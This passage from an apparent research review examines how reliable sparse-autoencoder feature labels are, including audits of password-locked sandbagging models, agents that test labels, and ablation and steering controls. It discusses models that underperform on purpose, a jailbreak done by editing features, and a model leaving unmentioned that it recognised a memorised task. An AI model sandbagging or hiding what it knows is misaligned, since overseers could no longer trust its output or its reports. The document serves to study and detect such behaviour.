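Another entry in Llama's list shows how expectations can influence which labels an auditor believes. Feature 13721, "Task list entries involving children's scheduled activities", ranked fourth by strength and was among the most active features in 608 samples, more than any other feature on the list. The tests consisted of reasoning problems, science questions, programming, hacking and noughts and crosses, so the label cannot describe what activated the feature in most of them. Anyone would dismiss this label, but an auditor may believe the one about refusing unethical requests because it matches what they are looking for, even though it comes from the same library and fits the transcripts no better.

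The other three features were stronger in the sandbaggers than in the original model. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this could have raised justified suspicion, even without the original model for comparison. But all three were also prominent on the Alpaca requests, where the models had no test to underperform on. The hedging feature was among Oak's ten strongest in 99 of 100 samples and the rejection feature in 60, while the programming-error feature was among Cedar's ten strongest in all 100. Their strength may reflect the red team's training in general, which also gave some models odd behaviors meant to confuse the auditors.

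### Feature 17006 and its control comparison

The researchers looked more closely at feature 17006, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, it activated significantly more on the tests than on the Alpaca requests, and the difference was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. Going by the label, Cedar seems to detect that it is giving wrong answers.

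The result depends on an adjustment. On the Alpaca requests, the feature was 1.01 units lower in Cedar, so the researchers shifted Cedar's values until the medians on those requests matched:

$$a' = a + (m_{\text{Llama}} - m_{\text{Cedar}})$$

Here a is the feature's activity in Cedar, and each m is a model's median activity on the Alpaca requests. Without the shift, the feature was not elevated on the tests, and it was never among Cedar's top features. The adjusted difference could therefore come from training having lowered the feature's activity on ordinary requests. Its strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming on each test.

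Oak provides a better control. After the same adjustment, the feature was again more active on the tests than in the original Llama, but it was just as active when the password had restored Oak's performance, so sandbagging did not cause the increase. The auditors on the blue team could not have made this comparison because they had neither the password nor the original model.

The researchers also changed the label when they wrote about the feature, though this did not affect the measurements. The original label for 17006, "Acknowledging potential for incorrect information", describes a candid assistant. The captions under the two comparison charts call it a feature related to "providing incorrect information", which sounds like a dishonest assistant.

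Taylor and colleagues disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. They had no SAEs for the three benign models in the game, so they could not estimate how often the method would falsely flag benign models. They compared Goodfire's labels with example texts by hand, which an agent that sees only labels cannot do. They recommend steering the suspicious features to get stronger evidence, but in an earlier steering experiment on sandbagging, a feature for Japanese emoticons also restored accuracy.

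### Labels as a guide to what a model will do

A description that explains a behaviour should help an observer predict when the behaviour will change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using ordinary behaviour instead of behaviour that researchers had implanted.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently based its wrong answers on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

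The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular prompt edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. With the SAE tool, it could make up to five calls per claim. Each call returned the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their Neuronpedia labels, so the predictor could read up to 2,400 labels per claim. It could not run new texts or steer.

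The labels did not help the predictor. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding the SAE tool changed its AUROC by −0.005, and the 95% interval included zero. Allowing more or fewer calls and tokens made no real difference, nor did using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, without success.

Inaccurate labels could be part of the reason. Few of the features that Meng and colleagues sampled from the same Gemma model had accurate Neuronpedia labels, though the features active on a given text may be easier to label than randomly sampled ones. But two other tools that don't use stored labels also didn't help, so better labels alone would probably not have been enough.

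A more general obstacle is that the tools show which concepts are present but not which caused the behaviour. In the randomNum example, accurate labels might mention programming, parameter names and numerical ranges, all of which are already visible in the transcript. None of these implies that renaming the parameters would fix the mistake. The tools sometimes improved the predictor's answer, for example by revealing that the target had memorised something, but misleading output cancelled out the gains.

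This also helps explain why SAEs can be useful in audits of specially trained models. An implanted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as AI regulation in response to a general question, so an agent can look for labels that don't fit. An ordinary mistake caused by something in the prompt doesn't produce labels that stand out in this way.

### Agents that test their descriptions

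Some agents can check for wrong labels by running new texts through the SAE. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that starts with an ordinary label and tries to improve it. InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that should not, and measures the feature's activation on all of them. It revises the label in response to the failures, up to four times, and orders all the versions by their average rank on seven measures.

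One feature had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". InterpAgent tested the feature and found that it responds to informal French, which the original label does not mention. The top revision reads "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". All four revisions still mention technology, but the agent may have kept that part of the original label only because it never tested informal French about other topics, such as food or football.

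The overall results are harder to interpret. The table shows how often a revised label came top.

| Model running the agent | Features | A revised label won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando read the three results as a consistent improvement, but each original label is compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores independent, a revision would score highest 80% of the time. If the four revisions were so alike that they effectively counted as one, a revision would score highest half the time. None of the three results is clearly above what we would expect if revising the labels did nothing. Comparing the original with only the final revision would be a fairer test. Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent could also run experiments, but its labels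 scored only about as well as the standard pipeline's.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find features without access to stored labels. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and asks it to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The agent can submit its own texts and see which features activate and how strongly. The benchmark then compares the agent's choice with a reference feature that people selected with the help of Neuronpedia.

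Each choice receives three scores. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is on texts that express the concept, with 100 for matching the reference. The activation score measures how well it separates those texts from others, some of them deliberately confusing, such as English sentences about Portuguese. The steering score measures how much the feature adds the concept to the model's output:

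$$\text{steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ s - \max(u, r))$$

Here s, u and r are a judge's average ratings, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the output expresses the concept with feature steering (s), no steering (u), and steering in a random direction of the same size (r). The experiment on deception features and consciousness lacked this kind of random-direction control.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
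|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |

The four best of the ten agents found features that nearly matched the reference features at telling texts apart but were only about half as effective for steering. This is not surprising, because the agents could not steer while searching and so never saw a feature's effect on the output. The procedure also set the steering strength for the agents' features by a different rule, which may explain part of the gap.

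When agents used their measurements well, they avoided mistakes that a labelling pipeline could easily make. While searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with a strength of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried other texts and measured 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it. A model that had seen only the sentences about cats would probably have labelled it "cats".

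But agents also misread results they had produced themselves. In a search for a Portuguese feature, the same model chose one that measured 3.81 on its Portuguese text and 4.50 on the English translation. The choice scored 13.9 overall. In another task, GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that measured 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this result as negligible in its report. If these agents had been writing labels for a library, both labels would have been wrong, and the agents' own logs would have contained the evidence.

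In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues apply the idea to attribution graphs. Their agents answer questions about a target model, such as whether a prediction relies on spurious features, by moving from node to node through a graph. The researchers report that the system matches or outperforms methods that do not use the graph at finding spurious features, extracting a word that the target has learned to keep secret, and jailbreaking the target by changing its features.

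The tasks differ in how much they rely on descriptions. A jailbreak works or fails whatever the features are called, and anyone can check a guessed secret word against the right answer. Calling a feature spurious is a judgement about what it represents, so a wrong description could change that judgement. In some tasks the agents can steer transcoder features, which gives them a possible way to check the descriptions.

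### Judging the agents against published answers

Researchers often evaluate such agents by comparing their conclusions with those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 and found that agreement can be misleading. The agent had to describe what individual parts of a model do in six published circuits. Most of these parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens.

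The agent designed its own experiments and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its descriptions matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one pass. Designing experiments did not consistently improve the match.

Published descriptions can be wrong. Experts had described an attention head in the small model Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A benchmark that treats the published label as correct would penalise an agent for reporting this.

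The agent may also already know the answer. One of the six circuits predicts the name "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked about this circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed its heads by number and described what each one does. During the analysis, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit.

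Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by corrupting the experimental results:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, so the systems were using the evidence to some extent. At those lower values, the systems may have filled in the damaged data from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have remained for them to read it.

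The researchers propose swapping the weights of two heads that an agent has grouped together, as an alternative to checking the grouping against published answers. If the two heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. The swap tests the grouping without relying on anyone's description, but it cannot show whether the group's name is right.

### Descriptions written afresh for each activation

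Some newer tools generate text about a model's internal activity instead of looking up a stored label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activity at a given token. Both can describe a combination of concepts that no single feature in a dictionary represents.

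Their record so far is mixed. On the AuditBench target that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, compared with 8 with SAEs, and activation oracles were one of the two strongest tools for examining the target's internals. In the prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues, neither kind of tool helped. When a prompt edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time.

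Supporters of these tools argue that they are most useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause or any internal data. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. An agent that reports the right cause after reading a description of the target model's internal activity may therefore have worked it out from the behaviour alone.

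Errors in generated descriptions are also harder to correct than errors in stored labels. A stored label belongs to a numbered feature, so anyone can check it against example texts and fix it for every later user. A generated description applies to one token in one text, so correcting it doesn't fix the next description, which may contain a different mistake.

Anthropic already uses interpretability tools to assess its own models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using these tools on questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

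## Labels reused to train other models and to run data pipelines

When a feature label becomes a training target or part of an automated prompt, usually nobody reads it, and a mistake in it can affect a new model or dataset with no visible sign of the error. When an agent reads the labels instead, it leaves a transcript in which a person could notice an odd one.

### Training a model to write labels

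Meng and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels to train SAEVerbalizer, a set of Gemma models that describe a feature without being given any text that activates it. They judged few of the labels accurate, so they filtered them before training.

The filter is another language model, Qwen3-30B. It reads a label beside up to 12 of the feature's most strongly activating texts, with the peak token marked in each. It scores from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is, then decides for each text whether the label fits. Labels that pass go through a stricter round with eight texts. To enter the training set, a label must score at least 4 on both scales and fit seven of the eight texts. The "gold" test sets require 5 on both.

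The filter does not seem too lenient. At layer 31, enough labels passed for a training set of 12,000 but not for one of 24,000. Including the 2,200 labels set aside for testing, at most about 26,000 of 262,000 passed, or 10%. Meng and colleagues had earlier inspected this layer by hand and found a coherent pattern and an accurate label for 11.5% of the features they checked. They also read 50 of the retained labels and found them generally sound.

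But Qwen, much like the model that wrote the labels, receives only texts that strongly activate the feature, so a label can still pass if it is too broad or ignores the feature's effect on the output.

For training, the researchers add the feature's direction d to the model's activity h at the last four tokens of a prompt that asks for "the target concept":

$$h' = h + 0.2\,n\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

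Here n is the average size of the activity at those tokens, so every feature enters at the same relative strength. Training then adjusts the later layers until the model completes the prompt with Neuronpedia's label. The trained model can then describe a new feature from its direction alone.

### What agreement with held-out labels can show

Meng and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out features. Qwen compared each new description with Neuronpedia's label and output yes or no, and a model's reference agreement is the share of yes outputs. The best model, with 27 billion parameters and 48,000 training labels, reached 52.3% on features that met the training standard, 56.1% on gold features, and 80.5% on gold features with low index numbers. Without training, the same model scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, so it had clearly learned something about how directions relate to labels.

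Qwen's instructions were lenient, requiring a yes if the two descriptions overlapped strongly, if one included the other, or if they had a strong direct association. A description much broader or narrower than the reference therefore counts as agreement. The paper also has no shuffled comparison, in which Qwen would compare each description with another feature's label, to measure how often Qwen would answer yes by chance to a typical-sounding label.

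A more basic limit is that the training labels and the reference labels come from the same source. Neuronpedia's labels describe only the texts that activate a feature. Suppose a feature makes a model write "John", but its label is about password software because of the texts that activate it. If SAEVerbalizer has learned to label features in the same way, it also answers "password software" and is marked correct, whereas the right answer, "the name John", would be marked wrong. A model can therefore score higher by repeating errors in the reference labels than by correcting them. Testing more features would not help, because their labels would have the same fault.

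Meng and colleagues concede that agreement does not show whether a description is correct, that the model may inherit errors from its training labels, and that nobody should treat its output as verified without independent checks.

Such checks matter more when the model is used on features outside its tests. SAEVerbalizer was trained only on features whose labels passed the filter, and its prompt does not include "no clear pattern" as a possible answer. If it were run on a whole dictionary, it would produce a fluent phrase for every feature, including the majority that seem to have no pattern. What it learned in training also carries over to other dictionaries. The 27B model reached 64.4% agreement on a dictionary of 65,000 features that it had not trained on. With an extra component that translates directions between models, it could also describe features of two smaller Gemma models. An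 error in the training labels can therefore affect the descriptions of features that those labels did not cover.

### Can a model improve on the labels it copies?

Some of SAEVerbalizer's descriptions look better than the labels it learned from. One feature peaks on the word "nasty" in texts about people, infections and software. Its Neuronpedia label is "describing bad or unpleasant things", and SAEVerbalizer's description is "nasty". But Meng and colleagues selected these examples and did not measure how often this happens.

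Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, did measure it. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts a feature's direction d into something the model can read as if it were a word in the prompt. The simplest version is

$$f(d) = a\,d + b$$

where a is a single number and b is a list of numbers that stays the same for every feature. They trained adapters on pairs of directions and labels, including those from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. To test a label, they had the model write short conversations from it and counted how many activated the feature at all. The table gives this hit rate for features left out of training.

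| Model and source of labels | Original label | Best of original and five paraphrases | Best of six adapter labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | 50.0% | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia | 36.6% | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |

The adapters beat the original labels on every model. They also beat the paraphrases on the Llama models and tied with them on Gemma. In detection tests, the adapters beat both on the 70B model but matched the original labels on the 8B model. Fifty-one features shared the Goodfire label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which had a hit rate of 2% for one of them. The adapter described that feature as event listeners and callback functions, and this description had a hit rate of 100%.

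Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy data, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. If the labels' errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n labels is

$$\text{error} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ is the typical size of the random errors and B is the error that all the labels share. Over 10,000 labels, the random part shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its original size and the shared part does not shrink at all. A model that learns from many labels does something similar, since it can ignore mistakes that follow no pattern but will learn those that do.

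Two of their experiments show that an adapter can completely absorb a trait its training labels share. In the first, they converted every training label to capital letters, and the adapter then wrote all its labels in capitals when they inserted the feature's direction at low strength, with little loss of accuracy. In the second, they gave adapters a direction of all zeros, which contains no information. An adapter trained on Goodfire's labels answered, "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", which sounds much like the labels in the sandbagging audit. Capital letters are harmless, but an adapter could presumably learn to describe topics instead of effects in the same way.

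Averaging may not explain the whole improvement, because measured activations also helped to choose the labels. For each feature, Pepper and colleagues generated six labels by varying the strength of the direction, chose the one with the best hit rate, and measured it again on fresh texts. This procedure is sound, and the capital-letters experiment shows roughly how much the selection helped. That adapter's hit rate was 42.8% at the best single strength and 60.7% with the best strength chosen for each feature. The original labels scored 50.8% on the same SAE, so without the selection the adapter would probably have scored lower than the labels it learned from.

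*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates imitating existing labels from learning from measured activations. The researchers also start by training their model to imitate Neuronpedia labels. The model then writes six candidate descriptions for each feature, another model writes four texts from each description, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They then train the first model further to prefer descriptions whose texts produced stronger activation.

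One of their tests counts the features that activate more on texts written to fit a description than on texts written not to fit it. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's default labels passed for 49% of features and the finished model's descriptions passed for 68%. The improvement came from training on measured activations. The first round added about 20 points and the second added a little more, so the model must have scored below about 48%, roughly the same as the labels, when it had only learned to imitate them.

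Part of that improvement didn't require training. Neuronpedia's default labels for these features came from GPT-4o mini, and labels that GPT-5 wrote from example texts passed for 63% of them. The activation reward is also biased toward descriptions that name a feature's most typical trigger, because that is the surest way to activate it. He et al. found that choosing from more candidates produced descriptions that were better at activating features but worse at predicting the effects of steering. This kind of training should correct many overly broad labels but may make others too narrow.

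### Labels corrupted on purpose

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses feature labels to find and fill gaps in training data for language models. GPT-4o mini summarises the ten texts that most activate each SAE feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests. The pipeline then lists the relevant features that are active in a reference collection but not in the current data. For toxicity, it found 214. A language model writes new texts from the summaries of these missing features, and the pipeline keeps only the texts that activate the intended feature.

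With the new data, the toxicity classifier's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100. This score is high when a classifier finds most of the toxic requests without flagging many harmless ones.

Li and colleagues then corrupted the annotations to test whether errors would reach the classifier. The table gives their coverage percentages as counts out of the 214 features.

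| Damage | Features that the new texts activated | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 62.60 |
| 10% of relevance judgements flipped | 165 | 61.55 |
| 20% of relevance judgements flipped | 156 | 59.69 |
| 20% of summaries cut short | 169 | 61.75 |
| 20% of summaries replaced with another feature's | 151 | 58.85 |

The largest drop is 3.75 points, and the researchers conclude that performance remains relatively stable. They add that even the worst result beats every rival method, though it beats the best rival, which scored 58.83, by only 0.02 points. The drop is also smaller than the standard deviation of 4.41 that they report for the undamaged pipeline, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the noise precisely. If the scores are taken at face value, replacing a fifth of the summaries removed about a sixth of the improvement, so the damage was roughly proportional to the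 number of bad summaries and the pipeline did not amplify it.

The final filter probably prevents much of the harm from wrong summaries. If the pipeline has the wrong summary for a feature about burglary, it may write texts about exam cheating. These texts don't activate the burglary feature, so the filter, which doesn't use the summaries, discards them. Most wrong summaries therefore leave gaps in the data instead of adding bad data.

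The test with flipped judgements was also milder than it sounds. The overlap that Li and colleagues report between the original and damaged lists is exactly what results from replacing 43 of the 214 features with 43 irrelevant ones. Flipping a fifth of all the judgements would have marked thousands of irrelevant features as relevant, because most of the SAE's 65,536 features have nothing to do with toxicity.

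More importantly, all of this noise was random. Suppose the 214 features fell into five equal groups, one of them about fraud. Random errors in 20% of the annotations would leave each group with about four fifths of its features, and the classifier would still be trained on examples of every kind of toxic request. If GPT-4o mini consistently failed to label the fraud features as toxic, the error rate would be the same, but the data would contain no examples written for fraud. The filter could not repair this, because it only checks texts the pipeline has already written. If the test contained little fraud, the overall score might barely change.

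Real annotation errors are more likely to follow this kind of pattern, because one model makes all the judgements. Li and colleagues had two people check a sample of the features GPT-4o mini had selected for toxicity, and both agreed with it on 84%. But they saw the same text excerpts as the model and did not check the features it had rejected. The same code could test the more worrying case by corrupting the annotations by subject, for example by marking every feature about fraud as irrelevant.

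### Labels written from other generated descriptions

A small experiment published on a forum in 2026 tested labels written from generated descriptions. For each of 40 random features in Gemma 3 27B, a natural-language autoencoder described the model's activity at the point where the feature was most active in each of its five most activating texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a label from those descriptions without seeing the texts. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the texts, as is usual.

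Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the experiment gives no evidence that the second-hand labels were worse. The extra step in making them could still easily introduce errors, because the autoencoder describes everything the model represents at a token, and the feature may be only a small part of that.

The low scores may come mostly from features that have no coherent pattern, rather than from either method. When Meng and colleagues inspected a dictionary of the same size for an earlier layer of this model, only 45 of 200 random features had a coherent pattern. If the same share applied here, a method that scored 90% on every coherent feature and 50% on the rest would average 59%. For one of the 40 features, no short label would have fitted both the three top texts about the online shop Redbubble and the eighth, which was about an Indian forest bandit.

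The write-up also states that about 40% of labels had a negative score on the embedding test and describes such labels as often misleading. A negative score means that the label was closer to texts that activate other features than to texts that activate its own. The average differences were only 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. If the labels contained no information, about half would score negative by chance. With 40 features, the 95% interval around 40% runs from 26% to 55%, which includes 50%, so the result is compatible with labels that are uninformative on this test. It does not establish that 40% of the labels describe the wrong concept, and it is even weaker evidence about Neuronpedia's labels in general. Repeating the comparison on features that people had first judged coherent would show whether the extra generated step does any harm.

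## How mistaken labels have been caught

A wrong label can sound as plausible as a right one, so researchers have caught mistakes mainly by testing the features. They have put trigger words into unrelated text, removed a feature to see whether anything changed, steered other features for comparison, and repeated published work on open models. In some of the cases below, researchers chose and interpreted the features themselves instead of using automated labels, but the same tests would work on labels from a library.

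### Inserting tokens and paraphrasing

A feature that activates on worked solutions to maths problems may respond to the reasoning, or only to words such as "wait" and "therefore" that often come with it. One way to find out is to put those words into text that contains no reasoning.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined supposed reasoning features in Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. For each combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts, they selected the 100 features whose activation increased most on reasoning text compared with ordinary web text, rather than starting from labels. Earlier studies had selected features by similar contrasts and interpreted them as reasoning features. The error at issue is in that interpretation, because the features do separate the two kinds of text, but that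 alone doesn't show that they represent reasoning.

For each feature, the researchers found the tokens with the highest average activation. They inserted a few of these into the web texts, sometimes as two- or three-token phrases or with the words that usually come before them. They measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with tokens} - \text{mean activation without}}{s}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the activations, pooled over both sets of texts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

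Across 22 combinations, the share of selected features that responded to the inserted tokens ranged from 45% to 90%. The table shows the combinations with the lowest and highest shares, and the average for the 14 combinations in the main results.

| | Large effect | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, maths | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
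| Average of 14 combinations | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |

The small effects are weak evidence. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens, so some of the small effects could be due to chance. The range in the main results for large effects alone is 23% to 66%, still high enough that a contrast alone is a poor reason to call something a reasoning feature.

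For each combination, the researchers then examined up to 20 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each feature detects, write texts that fit the guess but contain no reasoning, and paraphrase the reasoning texts that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a tenth of that activation.

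None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

The finding that no feature passed is less decisive than it sounds. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and it also made the final classification. The study appears to have no positive control, such as a feature already known to track French or coffee, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass. The test also uses reasoning that the model reads, while most people who look for a reasoning feature want to know about reasoning that the model does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may be spread over many features.

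They do give a mathematical reason to expect this kind of mistake. Suppose that the model's activity on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies in the same direction with strength a. The other is the rest of the reasoning, which has typical size b and varies from text to text across m other directions. SAE training penalises feature activity, with a weight λ. In an idealised SAE whose dictionary contains all the right directions, the cue survives with strength a − λ/2, however large m is. The share of the other part that survives, measured by its squared size, is at most

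$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If λ is half of b, this limit is 48% for 16 directions and 0.3% for 144. An SAE could therefore keep the word and lose nearly everything else, even though the language model represents both. Real training is more complicated, and the researchers use this simplified model only to motivate their tests.

Inserting tokens can test labels for concepts that shouldn't depend on any particular word. It can't provide evidence against the label "coffee", because a text with the word "coffee" inserted does mention coffee. Neither insertion nor paraphrasing shows how a feature affects the model's output.

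### Removing the feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, caught a mistake in their own first interpretation. They looked for features that distinguish GPT-2 Small's failures from its successes on the Mary and John task, which Haklay and colleagues also used. In this task, the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. It got 239 of 300 prompts right.

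Feature 17,491 differed most between failures and successes out of the 24,576 features in the SAE. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Neuronpedia labels it "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with a score of 96 out of 100.

None of the prompts was about cryptography, but in 45 of them the object that changed hands was "the keys", and the feature barely activated on the others. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation was that ordinary keys were activating the model's concept of a cryptographic key, which then interfered with choosing the name.

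To test this, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the model's activity at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts. Instead it fell from three correct answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%).

Two further checks weakened the explanation. In a baseline without the SAE, a simple classifier predicted failure from the model's 768 raw activation values with an AUROC of 0.929. It reached 0.927 with the 100 most relevant SAE features and 0.839 with feature 17,491 alone. When the prompts were regenerated with different random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% in all five sets, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one.

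Sorting the prompts by object showed that the label did not fit. Removing the feature showed that the feature was not a sufficient cause of the failures, but this result would have been the same whatever the label was.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe a feature for encryption that also activates on a homonym, but the right label is still unclear. The feature could equally well detect the word "keys" in any sense, in which case its label is too narrow because most of its strongest examples happen to be about encryption. Testing it on piano keys, and on texts about encryption that don't use the word, would help to decide. The researchers warn that the labels may be wrong and that one person interpreted the features in a single pass.

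The failures may not mean that GPT-2 confused the two people. The scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, and "the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car". The researchers released the model's predictions, so anyone can check whether this explains the failures.

If removing a feature doesn't have the expected effect, that is only weak evidence that the feature isn't a cause, because several features may carry the same information, or the damage may happen in an earlier layer. Seeing the expected effect doesn't confirm the feature's label either, as the "Texas" supernode showed.

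### Steering other features at the same strength

When steering changes a model's behaviour, any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. Ma and colleagues steered three of their supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, which hardly fits the last two. The experiment had no comparison direction, so it can't show whether those features matter for the questions or the steering simply damaged the model. Berg and colleagues' experiment on claims of consciousness also lacks one.

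Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested SAE features chosen to stop models from revealing personal data. They trained three models on invented medical records and examined three layers of each model for four kinds of data (names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses), which gave 36 cases. In each case, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised data in ten records, then tested it on 50 others. They did not use labels, so the test can only catch a false belief that a feature is specific to personal data.

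The intervention and its control were

$$h'_{\text{feature}} = h - 2\,z\,d \qquad\qquad h'_{\text{random}} = h - 2\,z\,\lVert d \rVert\, r$$

where h is the model's activity at a token, z is the feature's strength there, d is its direction and r is a random direction of length 1. Both changes have the same size and occur at the same tokens.

The usual measure of success is a fall in the average log-probability of the memorised tokens. By this measure, 17 of the 36 cases looked successful at a threshold of 0.3, which corresponds to reducing a token's probability by about 26%. In eight of the 17, however, the random directions reduced the log-probability more than the chosen feature did. Only one case passed when Lee and colleagues also required the memorised tokens to drop in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and both effects to be at least five times as large as with random directions.

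A random direction may be an unfair comparison, because it probably points somewhere the model's activity doesn't normally go. For four of the cases involving names, the researchers also used the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE as comparisons, scaled to the same size.

| Case | Change with the chosen feature | Average change with 20 others | Others with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
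| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

If the chosen feature were no different from the others, the probability of it ranking this high or higher would be

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of stronger controls}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

This gives p-values of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.71 and 1.00 for the four rows. In the first row, the gap between the two averages is much more persuasive than the p-value, which cannot go below 0.048 with only 20 controls. That row was also the only case that had passed every requirement. Suppressing its feature changed the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by at most one point, whereas the Qwen and Gemma interventions in the table lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points. Much of the apparent privacy protection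 in those two models may therefore have been general damage.

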